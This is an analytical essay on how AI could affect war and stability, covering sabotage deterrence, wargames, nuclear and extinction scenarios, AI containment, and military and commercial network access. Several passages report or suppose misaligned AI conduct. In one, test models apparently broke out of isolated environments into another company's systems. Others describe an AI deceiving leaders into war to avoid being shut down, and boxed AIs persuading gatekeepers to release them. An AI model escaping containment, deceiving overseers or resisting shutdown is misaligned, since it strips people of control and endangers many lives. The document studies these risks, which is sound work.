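Sabotage was Belmar's best choice in the middle row of the table, and it is the basis of the best-known proposal for keeping the peace during an AI race. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025) named the proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the company Scale AI. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the cold-war condition in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike.

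The argument concerns superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that built and controlled it could dominate the others, but losing control would endanger everyone. Rivals would therefore disable the project before it was finished, and a government that expected this would not try. Hendrycks and colleagues describe an escalating series of possible attacks.

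| Step | What the attacker does | What the victim probably notices |
|---|---|---|
| Spying | Watches developers' communications and facilities | Nothing |
| Covert sabotage | Secretly spoils the training of a model | Poor results that could have an ordinary cause |
| Open cyberattack | Disables a datacentre or its power supply | Obvious damage, though perhaps no obvious culprit |
| Physical attack | Strikes datacentres or power stations | An armed attack on its territory |
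| Wider hostilities | Attacks many datacentres, or threatens targets unrelated to AI | The start of a war |

Hendrycks and colleagues think this arrangement could be stable because AI projects are hard to defend. Building a datacentre deep underground would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and hackers or disloyal staff could still damage it. Each state's project would therefore be vulnerable to sabotage by the others, even without a treaty.

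They think states would have to work to keep the balance stable. States would need to make the steps of the escalation ladder clear to one another, so that nobody mistook a limited cyberattack for the start of a general war. States should also put large datacentres far from cities and improve their cyber tools so that they do not need to use missiles. Inspections could help rivals tell a dangerous project from an everyday AI service. AI systems might carry out these inspections and report only whether a site complied, to protect its secrets. The standoff would be temporary, and would give states a reason to accept verification.

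Hendrycks and colleagues cite two cases as evidence that leaders contemplate preventive attacks. The philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and American officials considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack took place. Israel did bomb an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and attack Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025, but neither Iraq nor Iran could retaliate with nuclear weapons. These cases suggest that governments are more willing to attack a weaker state's nuclear programme than a great power's.

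This pathway does not require the AI system to have network access. Arvia could disconnect its model from every outside computer, and Belmar might still bomb the building that houses it because of what the model could do for Arvia's armed forces.

### Thresholds, secrecy and retaliation

For the threat to deter, a state has to know when to carry it out. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr expects AI to improve through many small steps and at different speeds in different fields, so there would be no obvious moment to attack. If Belmar learned that Arvia's latest model was excellent at research, it could not easily tell whether the model was a routine upgrade or the last step before superintelligence. Belmar could start a conflict over an ordinary product, or wait for certainty and act too late.

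Secrecy makes the judgement harder. Mazarr, a RAND researcher, doubts that spies could measure a rival's progress well enough to justify a war. He and two colleagues predicted that each side would watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia". The inspections that Hendrycks and colleagues recommend would ease this problem, but states might refuse them. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that military and civilian AI are so alike that inspectors would need deep access to tell them apart, and this access might expose industrial or military secrets.

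Training runs often fail for ordinary reasons, which Hendrycks and colleagues see as useful cover for sabotage. But a government could also mistake a software bug for sabotage and blame a rival. Sabotage that nobody notices also does little to deter, because the victim may repair the fault and continue.

Mueller argues that if the victim of an attack damaged the attacker's AI projects in return, an attacker that was already losing the race might gladly accept the exchange. The victim might therefore have to threaten something worse, and the attacker might doubt that it would carry out the threat. Explicit red lines could make the threat more believable, but they would also show a rival how far it could safely go. If the victim could not identify the attacker, it would not know whom to punish.

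Mazarr also doubts that either the United States or China could carry out the largest attacks without nuclear weapons, because each would have to hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland. This objection applies less to sabotaging one leading project, although the victim might move the work elsewhere.

His objection to the cold-war comparison is stronger. Mutual assured destruction rested on each side's ability to retaliate after an attack, whereas MAIM rests on a standing threat to attack first. In a crisis, a government that had to stop a rival's project before it finished would have less time to check an alarm than one whose missiles would survive an attack.

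Mazarr proposes that the two governments promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while they improve their intelligence gathering, keep up in AI and make their societies harder to disrupt. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) likewise favours resilience over winning or slowing the race. These measures would reduce what an attacker could hope to gain, and a state could begin many of them without its rival's agreement.

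The promises are the weaker part because, as Patell and Guest point out, a penalty that restrains a government today might seem trivial once AI had made it overwhelmingly powerful, and its leadership or aims could change. They look for arrangements that would make it hard for a state to break its promises, though some of these depend on technology that does not exist. The two approaches also conflict, because a state that hardens its datacentres becomes less vulnerable to the sabotage that MAIM depends on.

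So far, fear of a sudden defeat seems limited. Mazarr wrote in early 2026 that neither government appeared to expect a single decisive moment, and that most reports described Chinese experts as seeing a gradual contest. This could change quickly if one side made an unexpected advance.

### The CSIS experiment with an unknown rival

A government may know that a rival uses AI but not how much. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* tested how this uncertainty affects decisions in a crisis. In early 2023, researchers ran two tabletop exercises with a total of 29 players, each with at least ten years' experience in national security. The players led Green, a fictional nuclear power whose ally Orange had a maritime dispute with another nuclear power, Purple. The researchers randomly divided the players into two groups whose briefings differed only in the intelligence on Purple's AI. One group knew how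 much AI Purple had, and the other knew only that it had some.

Purple escalated over three rounds, following moves the researchers had fixed in advance without telling the players. It first pressured Orange, then struck a naval base and an airfield, killing four of Green's military advisers. In the last round it attacked widely with conventional weapons, hitting Green's early-warning radars and bomber bases, and threatened to use nuclear weapons. In each round the players chose from a menu of responses.

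| What CSIS compared | Difference between the groups |
|---|---|
| Mix of diplomatic, economic, information and military tools | Not statistically significant |
| Severity of the first response | Not statistically significant |
| Parts of Purple's military network chosen as targets | Not statistically significant |
| Perceived risk of nuclear escalation, in rounds two and three | Not statistically significant |
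| Conventional military response in round three | Significantly more aggressive when Purple's AI was unknown |

The players who did not know the extent of Purple's AI argued for "escalating to de-escalate", hoping that a stronger conventional strike would make up for their uncertainty. In the first round, medium-strength signals had made up 60 per cent of their choices, compared with 36 per cent in the other group. Yet they also made more effort to reach Purple through diplomats. Uncertainty seems to have made them more eager both to talk and to probe.

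CSIS treats the first four rows as evidence against the view that AI is inherently escalatory. The experiment cannot show this, because both groups faced a rival with AI. CSIS recommends adding a third group that faces a rival without AI, which would provide the missing comparison. With about 15 players in each group, a real difference could also go undetected. The one significant result also calls for caution, because six independent tests with the usual 5 per cent error rate have about a 26 per cent chance of producing at least one false positive.

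The players also faced AI that helped a rival's staff, and no one told them that Purple was about to gain a decisive advantage. The study is therefore weak evidence about whether leaders would start a preventive war. It does offer some evidence that hiding military AI could provoke a harsher response once fighting has begun, which supports the case for transparency that both supporters and critics of MAIM make.

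### What an AI system would need to start a war

In all these cases people decide to fight. For an AI system to bring about a war deliberately, four conditions would have to hold.

An AI system would seek war only if war served one of its goals. A person might give it such a goal. Hendrycks and colleagues mention ChaosGPT, an AI agent that someone instructed to cause harm, though it achieved nothing. War could also be a means to another end. For example, a system that expected people to shut it down might benefit if they were busy fighting one another. The system would also have to choose between acting now and waiting. Waiting would hurt a system that expected its developers to replace it soon, but help one that expected to become more capable.

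An AI that sought war would have to predict how governments would react, adjust its plan when they surprised it, and conceal its purpose over many steps.

It would need a route to act, either through write access to other systems or through human relays.

Finally, people or machines would have to respond with force. An AI system that controlled no weapons could still cause a war between two governments, but they would have to believe there was a threat and decide to use their own weapons. Automated defences could replace some of those decisions.

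### RAND's study of nuclear war and extinction

RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (May 2025) examines the most extreme outcome. Its lead author, Michael Vermeer, explains the reasoning in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They asked whether an AI system could kill everyone, leaving aside whether it would try.

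For the nuclear case, Vermeer and his colleagues assumed that an AI system could somehow launch all of the more than 12,000 warheads held by nine countries. The explosions would not reach everyone because people are too numerous and too spread out. Even if the system targeted the places with the most to burn, the fires would produce less ash than the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs. There are also too few warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland. The researchers concluded that such a war would be cataclysmic but would probably leave survivors who could rebuild the species. They considered engineered disease and extremely powerful greenhouse gases more plausible routes to extinction, though immensely difficult ones.

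Extinction is a very high bar, since a war could kill billions of people without causing it. The study is more useful here for its list of four capabilities that an AI system would need to cause extinction, though starting a war would take less.

| Needed to cause extinction, according to RAND | Needed to start a war |
|---|---|
| An objective of causing extinction | Any goal that a war would serve |
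| Control of key physical systems, such as the means to launch nuclear weapons | Not needed if governments fire their own weapons |
| The ability to persuade people to help, and to hide its actions for long enough | Some deception, perhaps only for a few days in a crisis |
| The ability to keep going without people | Needed only if the system's goal extends beyond a war that destroys its support |

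Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly create a system with all four capabilities, perhaps by accident. The Sociable, summarising the report, writes that AI could cause considerable devastation if someone programmed it to do so and gave it enough access to critical systems and the power to make decisions. People disagree about whether developers would grant such access.

Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* objects that an AI system would not have to kill everyone at once, because if people had permanently lost control, it could take as long as it liked to kill the survivors. This is a fair criticism of any analysis that ignores what could happen after a nuclear war. But it assumes that people have already lost control, and a system they could no longer control might have little use for a war.

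### Objections to the scenario

One objection is that an AI system needs electricity, chips and people to maintain its machines, and a nuclear war would deprive it of all three. RAND's fourth requirement reflects this dependence. According to the argument from patience, a system could wait until it no longer needed people. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that future robots might give an AI system a physical foothold of its own. Both answers postpone the scenario until robots can run power stations and chip factories. A system might also seek a smaller war that spared its datacentres, or pursue a goal that did not require it to survive.

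Another objection is that armed forces keep nuclear launch systems apart from other networks. Fearon works through this in an imaginary exchange. If AGI could break into a nuclear command system, a state should rigorously disconnect the system from outside networks. If AGI could instead manipulate or blackmail the people who run it, Fearon says he is "not sure what could be done". He adds that an AI system with such power over people would create so many other problems that nuclear weapons might not be among the five worst. He also says he has no considered view on AI systems with their own agendas.

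Separation protects well against a computer firing the missiles itself, but less completely against deception, because a president given a false account of a rival's actions can still order a launch through a perfectly secure system. Independent sensors would make such deception harder.

The remaining objection is that people would still have to be willing to fight. Leaders have often held back after real attacks, and an AI that faked one would have to persuade them despite conflicting evidence. Mueller sets aside the possibility that AI could gain control of large military forces and start wars by itself, calling it "unlikely and avoidable" at least in the near term. Those who worry about persuasion can reply that, instead of inventing a quarrel, a system could wait for a real crisis, when each government already expected the worst, and supply evidence that leaders were ready to believe.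 But advisers, allies and the rival government would have chances to expose the deception, and a failed attempt would put them on guard.

The scenario is therefore possible in principle, but it requires much more than a faulty chatbot or a stray cyber agent, either of which can contribute to a crisis unintentionally.

### When countermeasures look like an attack

A government might also escalate a crisis while trying to stop a rogue AI, one acting outside human control. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise on the early stages of such a crisis. Participants played the American president's senior security advisers after rogue AI agents had carried out a global cyberattack. They found that identifying the source of the attack was key to shaping international responses. An adviser who mistook the agents for a Chinese or Russian operation might recommend retaliation against a government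 that was also a victim.

Measures against a rogue AI could do more harm than the mistake they are meant to correct. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) considers three drastic measures that the United States might take alone if a rogue AI had spread around the world and threatened humanity: nuclear explosions in space to damage electronics on the ground, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialised AI programs that would hunt the rogue system.

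The nuclear option carries the clearest risk of war. Vermeer estimates that covering a tenth of the Earth's land with a strong enough electromagnetic pulse would take about 150 detonations. Other countries would see the United States launch nuclear weapons that crippled their infrastructure, and without credible communication this would look exactly like a pre-emptive nuclear strike. Nuclear-armed adversaries, and even partners, might respond in kind, which would be inadvertent escalation.

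The pulse might not work. Ordinary building materials would shield many computers, and nobody can predict the damage without trying it. The pulse could also cripple the power and communications that people would need to fight the AI. An internet shutdown would be less likely to look like a nuclear attack, but it would be very hard to complete and would disrupt essential services. The hunting programs are speculative, and their makers might lose control of them too.

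Vermeer concludes that governments should coordinate before such an emergency, because measures taken alone and at short notice are risky and likely to fail. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed on a channel for AI incidents, which either government could use to warn that a strike was not aimed at the other side. But the two governments would first have to settle whether the channel covers an AI system that neither controls, and a warning would help only if the other government believed it.

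## The dispute over whether developers would grant network access

Critics of scenarios about rogue AI or stray cyber agents argue that such systems could do little harm unless people connected them to something dangerous, and that sensible people would refuse to do so. Their opponents think developers will connect them anyway, or that someone else will.

### Why people might refuse

The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker gives the best-known version of the objection in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*. He writes that an AI system that wanted power would remain "an impotent brain in a vat" without human cooperation, because people would have to build its processors, supply its electricity and let it control machines. He finds it contradictory to imagine people clever enough to design an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to "give it control of the universe without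 testing how it works". His advice about a malevolent doomsday computer is not to build one. In 2018, Futurism's *AI Could Start A Nuclear War* similarly argued that AI would trigger a nuclear war only if people chose to build AI that could.

Even a selfish or reckless leader has a reason to keep AI away from nuclear launch systems, because if faulty software fired a missile, the retaliation might destroy the country's own cities. Armed forces also keep these systems separate from other networks, so an AI agent on the public internet has no obvious route to them.

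Armed forces that want help from AI can still give it very little access. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) lists several ways to control an AI system without changing the model itself, including monitoring, fail-safes and "least privilege", the rule that a program gets only the permissions its task requires. For example, software that schedules repairs for a missile battery needs to read the parts records and write to a calendar. It doesn't need permission to send commands to the launcher, and without that permission it can do no worse than schedule repairs badly.

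Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that intelligence alone does not give a system control over its surroundings. Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a summary of their essay, quotes them comparing work on making models inherently safe to "trying to make a computer that cannot be used for bad things". Criminals use computers, and banks respond mainly by protecting accounts.

Pinker also argues that rich countries have long been able to put government cameras in every bar and bedroom, but that democracies have not done so, because their citizens would resist. This is a good reason not to assume that people will do whatever technology allows. But it applies less well to secret military programmes, because citizens cannot resist network access they don't know about.

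### The older plan to keep AI in a box

Around 2010, people who doubted the danger often assumed that developers would keep an advanced AI in a "box", cut off from the world physically and digitally, and let only trained gatekeepers talk to it. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) studied a version they called an Oracle AI, which only answers questions. They concluded that even this narrow approach presented considerable challenges.

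The Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, lists other measures from this period on its page *AI Boxing (Containment)*. Developers could deny the system control of any machinery, restrict what it says to people and what they say to it, or periodically reset its memory. They could also run it in a virtual world, where it might reveal hostile intentions before it could do any real damage.

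The gatekeepers were an obvious weak point. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, tested this by playing the AI in private text conversations. The other player acted as the gatekeeper and could win by refusing to let him out. By his own account, Yudkowsky won three of five games. In one of those wins, the gatekeeper released him despite standing to lose $20. Justin Corwin, another enthusiast, played 26 games and also persuaded many of his gatekeepers, though not all.

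The games are weak evidence about real gatekeepers. According to the Alignment Forum, Yudkowsky's opponents were volunteers who had to listen for at least two hours, and the transcripts are not public. Nothing important depended on the result, and the gatekeepers had no colleagues to consult. A real laboratory could require two people to approve any release and could end a conversation that turned to release. Still, the games show that someone who has firmly decided to refuse may change their mind after a long conversation with another human, and a future AI system might be more persuasive.

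Much of this early work asked whether a box would hold. It gave less attention to whether developers would use one.

### How useful an isolated system would be

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares now argue that developers will not keep an AI isolated. *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, a page that accompanies their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls a completely isolated AI "safe, but useless". Owners who buried the computers under a dozen metres of concrete and never went near them would get nothing for their money. Any channel through which the owners benefit, they argue, also lets the system affect the world.

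A system that can only answer questions would still have uses, so "useless" is too strong. A mathematician could copy a proof from an isolated computer and check each step with a simple program, without trusting the AI. An intelligence agency could use an isolated model to translate captured documents. The benefit depends on how much easier it is to check an answer than to produce it. Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind an AI that invents technology beyond human understanding, and its answers would be among the hardest to check.

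For everyday work, the main drawback of isolating an AI system is the extra labour. If a programming task takes 200 commands, and a person needs 30 seconds to copy each one to another computer and bring back the result, the copying takes 100 minutes. If the system can run the commands itself, the person can do other work or supervise several tasks at once. A developer that sells the connected version will probably win the customer, even though the isolated one gives equally good answers.

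The argument therefore makes it likely that owners will give the system some access, but they need not give it full access. A company can let an AI agent run programs on a test machine while denying it access to the payroll, and an air force can let a model read weather reports without connecting it to an aircraft.

### What competition rewards

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that a cautious company would lose to a more reckless one. This could happen even if every company calculated the risks correctly. In an invented example, connecting a product to the internet would earn its developer $10 million but add a 5 per cent chance of an accident that did $400 million of damage. The developer would have to pay for only $100 million of that damage, an expected loss of $5 million, so it would connect the product even though the total expected damage was $20 million.

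A developer that had to pay for all the damage would refuse to grant network access. A government deciding whether to let AI fire nuclear weapons is closer to this position, because its own population would suffer the retaliation. Fear of an enemy can still push the government towards automation, as it did with the Soviet Perimeter system, though by most accounts officers kept the final decision. So the competition that leads companies to connect shopping assistants to networks doesn't show that governments will connect nuclear missiles.

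Two recent products illustrate the commercial pressure. On 8 September 2026, Meta released Muse, a personal agent that can browse the web, send emails and book travel. Three weeks later, OpenAI launched a rival called Dots (Emily Forlini, *OpenAI unveils 'dots' to rival to Meta's Muse*, 2026). OpenAI had probably started work on Dots before it could see how well Muse would sell, since three weeks is hardly long enough to build such a product from scratch.

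OpenAI at first offered Dots only to customers paying at least $100 a month. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, explained that the agents needed a lot of computing power and that a limited release would show how people used them. On 2 December OpenAI extended Dots to its $20 plan, citing more efficient models. Cost seems to have delayed the wider release at least as much as caution did.

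Meta has a financial reason to give its agent, Muse, more access. *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when the agent helps them make a sale. Shopping is already the most common use, and the average purchase is more than $200. If Muse could only recommend products, Meta would find it harder to show that the agent had produced a sale.

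Anthropic's experience shows how hard it is for a developer to hold back alone. In February 2026 the company dropped its promise to pause development if it thought its models were unsafe. Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* quotes Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, as saying the company had hoped its unilateral commitments might lead to a treaty or legislation, but that this had not happened. The promise was about building models, not connecting them to networks, so it is only indirect evidence about network access.

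Companies that act recklessly can also lose out to more careful competitors. Uber suspended its tests of self-driving cars after one killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, and later sold the business. Cruise, owned by General Motors, lost its permits in California in 2023 after one of its cars dragged an injured woman along a street, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis the next year. Waymo, which had expanded more cautiously, became the leading American operator. But regulators and customers reacted only after people had been hurt, and this kind of correction works much less well for a product whose first serious accident might start a war.

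### Access granted by users and customers

Users, as well as developers, make decisions about access. Dots can act only through the accounts and services its user connects, according to *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026). One user may let it read a calendar, while another gives it access to email, shopping and work files. Ortiz reports that it can now sign in to websites with passwords the user has stored, although the user must still approve purchases made through OpenAI's payment feature.

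Default settings influence these choices. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* states that Dots are on by default for ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations. An employer that does not want them must notice this and switch them off.

Independent programmers can also give a model network access. In March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, a game developer published Auto-GPT, free software that let the model search the web and run programs in a loop. GPT-4 ran on OpenAI's computers, so the company could have cut off anyone who misused it. A developer cannot cut off people who run a downloaded model on their own computers.

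People who have a downloadable model can also avoid another company's restrictions. When Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, was responding to a cyberattack in July 2026, it first tried a leading American model, but the model's safeguards hindered the work. Its staff then switched to an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai (Kahn and Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out*). Hugging Face was defending itself, but an attacker could make the same switch.

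Still, users can give an AI system only the access they have, and personal email accounts don't control missiles. A careless official might expose sensitive messages by connecting an agent to a work account, but armed forces control the connections that matter most for weapons.

Those forces are also powerful customers. After Anthropic refused to let the US military use Claude without limits on mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, the defence secretary labelled the company a "supply chain risk", according to the website AI Productivity. A developer can refuse network access, but it may lose a large customer that has other suppliers.

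The owner of the system an agent tries to reach can also refuse access. Amazon blocked Meta's agent Muse within two weeks of its release, even though Meta had built it to shop and its users wanted it to, according to Slashdot's *Meta's New 'Personal AI Agent' Muse Beats ChatGPT in Downloads* (2026). An armed force can likewise keep outside agents off its networks, whatever their developers and users want. This supports the critics, provided the block works against an agent that tries to get around it.

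### A person as the connection

Another reply to the objection concedes that developers might isolate an AI system completely. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine one that is allowed to speak to only one person, Alice. Her employers want new technology from it, so she builds what it describes, including parts she doesn't understand, and in effect becomes the system's "arms and legs". Alice might never be deceived or pressured, because following the system's instructions is her job, though they point out that readers often mistake the example for a claim about manipulation.

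Pinker is right that an AI system needs people's cooperation, but they may give it in the course of normal work, without meaning to give the system any power. The analyst who passed on a chatbot's misidentification of a Chinese ship's cargo gave this kind of help. RAND's *Will Artificial Intelligence Undermine Nuclear Stability?* (2018) likewise warned that AI could make nuclear war more likely even if it never directly controlled a nuclear weapon.

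A human relay such as Alice differs from a network cable because she works at human speed and can refuse, ask a colleague or go home for the night. People can also judge some outputs better than others. Alice cannot tell what an unfamiliar machine will do, whereas an officer who receives a recommendation to bomb a command post knows what the bombing would involve. It is harder for him to know whether the stated reason is true, and independent evidence would help him with that more than a deeper understanding of the AI would.

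The argument about Alice therefore shows that an isolated AI can do harm. But it gives much less support to scenarios that require thousands of actions a minute, or actions that anyone carrying them out would recognise as monstrous.

### What developers have done since 2023

Yudkowsky and Soares write that the old debate about keeping AI in a box now seems "quaint", because AI companies are making every effort to connect their systems to the internet. The products released since 2023 largely support their description of the companies.

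| Date | Product | What it could do |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | ChatGPT's browsing plugin, from OpenAI | Fetch web pages, but not submit forms |
| October 2024 | Claude's "computer use", from Anthropic | Move a cursor, click and type |
| January 2025 | Operator, from OpenAI | Fill in forms and order goods, with the user typing any passwords |
| May 2025 | Codex, from OpenAI | Write and run code, at first without internet access while it worked |
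| September 2026 | Muse, from Meta, and Dots, from OpenAI | Browse, send emails and make purchases through a user's accounts |

OpenAI often began with narrow permissions and widened them. In 2023 it said it had left out forms and transactions because they carried more risk. In June 2025, less than three weeks after launching the coding agent Codex, it let users turn on internet access and warned them of the dangers. Operator asked users to type their own passwords, whereas Dots can now use stored ones. Developers can restrict an agent's permissions, as critics say, but these restrictions did not last long once customers wanted more.

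Millions of people now use such agents. More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse by 21 October 2026, and a quarter of them used it daily, according to figures from Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reported by Osmonbekov. The Information's *Meta's Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*, which draws on internal data from the weeks after the launch, reports that just over 3 million people gave the agent at least one instruction a week and more than 4 million used it in some way.

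OpenAI has not published a comparable figure for Dots. ChatGPT has more than 100 million paying subscribers and about 1.2 billion weekly users, according to *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026). The subscriber total includes individuals and businesses that do not necessarily use an agent, but it indicates how many more people OpenAI could reach.

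These products disprove the claim that no developer would connect an AI to the internet. The companies did not limit network access to their weaker systems either. Forlini reports that Dots initially ran on GPT-6 Astra, which was OpenAI's most capable model at the time. Pinker's wording is somewhat easier to defend, because he ridiculed the idea of handing over control without testing. OpenAI spent two months refining Dots with its higher-paying customers before the wider release, and it still requires approval for some actions.

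The success of shopping agents does not refute the separate claim that no one would give an AI write access to weapons. Consumer companies can tolerate frequent small errors. If 2.5 million people each gave an agent one task a day, and the agents got one task in 10,000 wrong, they would make 250 mistakes a day, most of which a refund or an apology could fix. No government would accept anywhere near that many mistaken missile launches.

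That second claim is also too broad, because armed forces have long let simpler software, such as that in the Patriot missile system, fire weapons. The claim is most plausible for nuclear weapons and for general-purpose AI systems, whose behaviour is harder to predict. Testing it requires evidence about what armed forces have connected AI systems to, and consumer products can't provide that evidence.

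### When access exceeds what the developer granted

One assumption in the argument so far is that an AI system has only the access people give it. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models it was testing without internet access had reached the internet and entered Hugging Face's systems.

An AI system can gain network access that its developer refused to grant, if the developer's restrictions fail to contain it. Showing that no sensible developer would connect a dangerous AI therefore does not show that such an AI would stay disconnected.

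The circumstances limit how far the incident generalises. OpenAI was testing the models' hacking ability and had deliberately turned off some of the safeguards it uses in its products. The company believes the models were trying to do well in the test, and nothing suggests that harming Hugging Face was their goal. Its staff also detected and stopped the intrusion.

Kahn and Forlini also report that one of the models had left isolated environments during other tests, without entering another company's systems, and that Anthropic had disclosed a similar case with its model Mythos. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who has long studied how to confine AI, told them to expect more such incidents because AI models are "fundamentally unpredictable and ultimately uncontrollable". A few failures cannot establish those claims. To estimate how often isolation fails, researchers would need to know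 how many tests ended without an escape and how strong the isolation was in each.

One reply is that developers can build better isolation. OpenAI introduced stricter controls after the incident and said it was strengthening containment and monitoring. Stronger methods also exist. A computer with no network cable or radio cannot reach the internet through a software flaw alone, and some secure sites use hardware that physically lets data travel in only one direction. A laboratory could use such equipment for its most dangerous tests and give its everyday products more network access.

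Better isolation takes time and makes work less convenient. OpenAI acknowledged that its new controls would slow its research, so a company under pressure from rivals has a reason to relax such controls later. Outside inspectors or legal requirements could make relaxing them harder, and would also reassure a careful company that its competitors faced the same burden.

Armed forces have more experience isolating networks than AI companies do, and they too have seen isolation fail. In 2008 malicious software got into the Pentagon's classified networks after someone plugged an infected flash drive into a military laptop. The Pentagon spent months cleaning up and temporarily banned such drives. That software was far less capable than a current AI agent, and it got in because people needed to move files between networks. A closed military network still needs new maps, software updates and intelligence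 reports, so its owners have to check everything that comes in as well as keep the network disconnected.

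## What access armed forces have given AI systems

The United States has deliberately brought leading AI models onto its closed military networks. Published documents show this but give far less detail about what the models are allowed to do there, and they cover the United States much better than any other country.

### The January 2026 strategy

The Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Pentagon, published its AI Acceleration Strategy in January. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, wanted all three million staff to have leading models "at all classification levels", which would include secret and top-secret networks. He also widened read access by ordering the armed services to list their data and the ways software can reach them, and by requiring any office that refuses a data request from the Pentagon's central AI office to justify its refusal within seven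 days.

The strategy contains weaker evidence of write access. One of its seven main projects, Agent Network, is meant to help with everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". A kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, and an agent carrying out some of those steps might need permission to send orders to other systems. But the phrase describes an aim, and the Pentagon says the agents do not select or strike targets autonomously.

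Hegseth also wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how well a model's behaviour matches what people want. That instruction counts against expecting armed forces to be cautious about access, although he was writing about adopting AI in general, not about connecting it to weapons.

### GenAI.mil

Ordinary staff access these models through GenAI.mil, a portal that the Pentagon announced in December 2025 with Google's Gemini as its first model. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the portal added ChatGPT and xAI's Grok on 31 August 2026. All three are cleared for Impact Level 5, which covers sensitive but unclassified data. The Department of War describes the portal as offering models at that level "and above", but the August releases fell short of Hegseth's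 aim.

The military version of ChatGPT mainly offers chat, files, projects and customised assistants, and staff can use it for tasks such as filling in travel forms. One official complained that GenAI.mil did not let him build agents, connect other software to the models or use them in his inbox (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). But in July, members of the GenAI.mil task force trained sailors in Hawaii to build AI agents, so permissions may differ between units. On this evidence, GenAI.mil's models can read what users give them and have little write access.

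The same official said that 20 minutes with Claude on a home computer could replace four hours of work on government systems. If many colleagues agree, people inside the armed forces will push for agents with more access, as will the companies that sell the agents.

### The most secret networks

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon raised the number of suppliers authorised for its most highly classified networks from one to eight, according to Kane and Chaudhry. The Breaking Defense report they cite counts seven firms, so the eight may include the supplier that was already authorised. Authorisation allows a company's model to run on a network, but it does not show whether anyone has installed the model or what the model may read or change.

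Some of the new models are in use, however. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in September that users of Maven, the targeting platform used in the Iran war, had worked with newer versions of ChatGPT and with Grok. Because Maven draws on secret intelligence, this is good evidence that the models can read data on a closed network. Users can also order strikes through Maven, but that does not mean the language models can.

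### The June 2026 memorandum

On 5 June, President Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum on AI in national security. Kane and Chaudhry write that it requires the armed forces to deploy new models within a month. The text published by the White House calls for the most advanced models "without delay" but has no such deadline. The 30-day target comes from the January strategy. In a separate executive order signed on 2 June, Trump asked developers to share certain new models with the government up to 30 days before other partners get them, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*.

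NSPM-11 could change AI models' read and write access, though it does not show that any particular model has either. It requires agencies to start exchanging data and models across separate secure networks within 120 days, which could let one model draw on information from several networks. Agencies must also ensure that no company can block, disable or secretly alter an AI system the armed forces depend on. A supplier that discovered a dangerous fault would therefore have to persuade the government to switch the system off.

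Trump also rescinded Joe Biden's 2024 memorandum on the same subject and its guidance. The guidance included a framework barring agencies from using AI to remove people from steps critical to a president's nuclear decision. NSPM-11 contains no equivalent ban, though it requires a new governance policy and a classified annex within 90 days. The policy that Congress wrote into the defence act for 2025 still applies.

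| Document or programme | Network | Permission it shows |
|---|---|---|
| AI Acceleration Strategy | Classified and unclassified | Orders for wider read access, and an aim of using agents in the kill chain |
| GenAI.mil | Mainly unclassified | Read access to what users supply, and little write access |
| Clearances of May 2026 | Most highly classified | Neither |
| NSPM-11 | All national security systems | Neither, but it orders more sharing between networks |

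### Who sets the permissions

Several officials share the decision about access. Before new software runs on a military network, an official must formally accept the risk by signing an authorisation to operate. Hegseth told offices to speed this up by accepting one another's authorisations, and he created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not set by law. New autonomous weapons usually need approval from senior officials under Directive 3000.09, but software that only recommends targets or moves data does not. A commander and the people who run the network may decide that software's permissions between themselves.

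The European Union's AI Act excludes defence entirely (Constantin, 2026, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*). European armed forces therefore answer to their own governments on what access they give AI systems.

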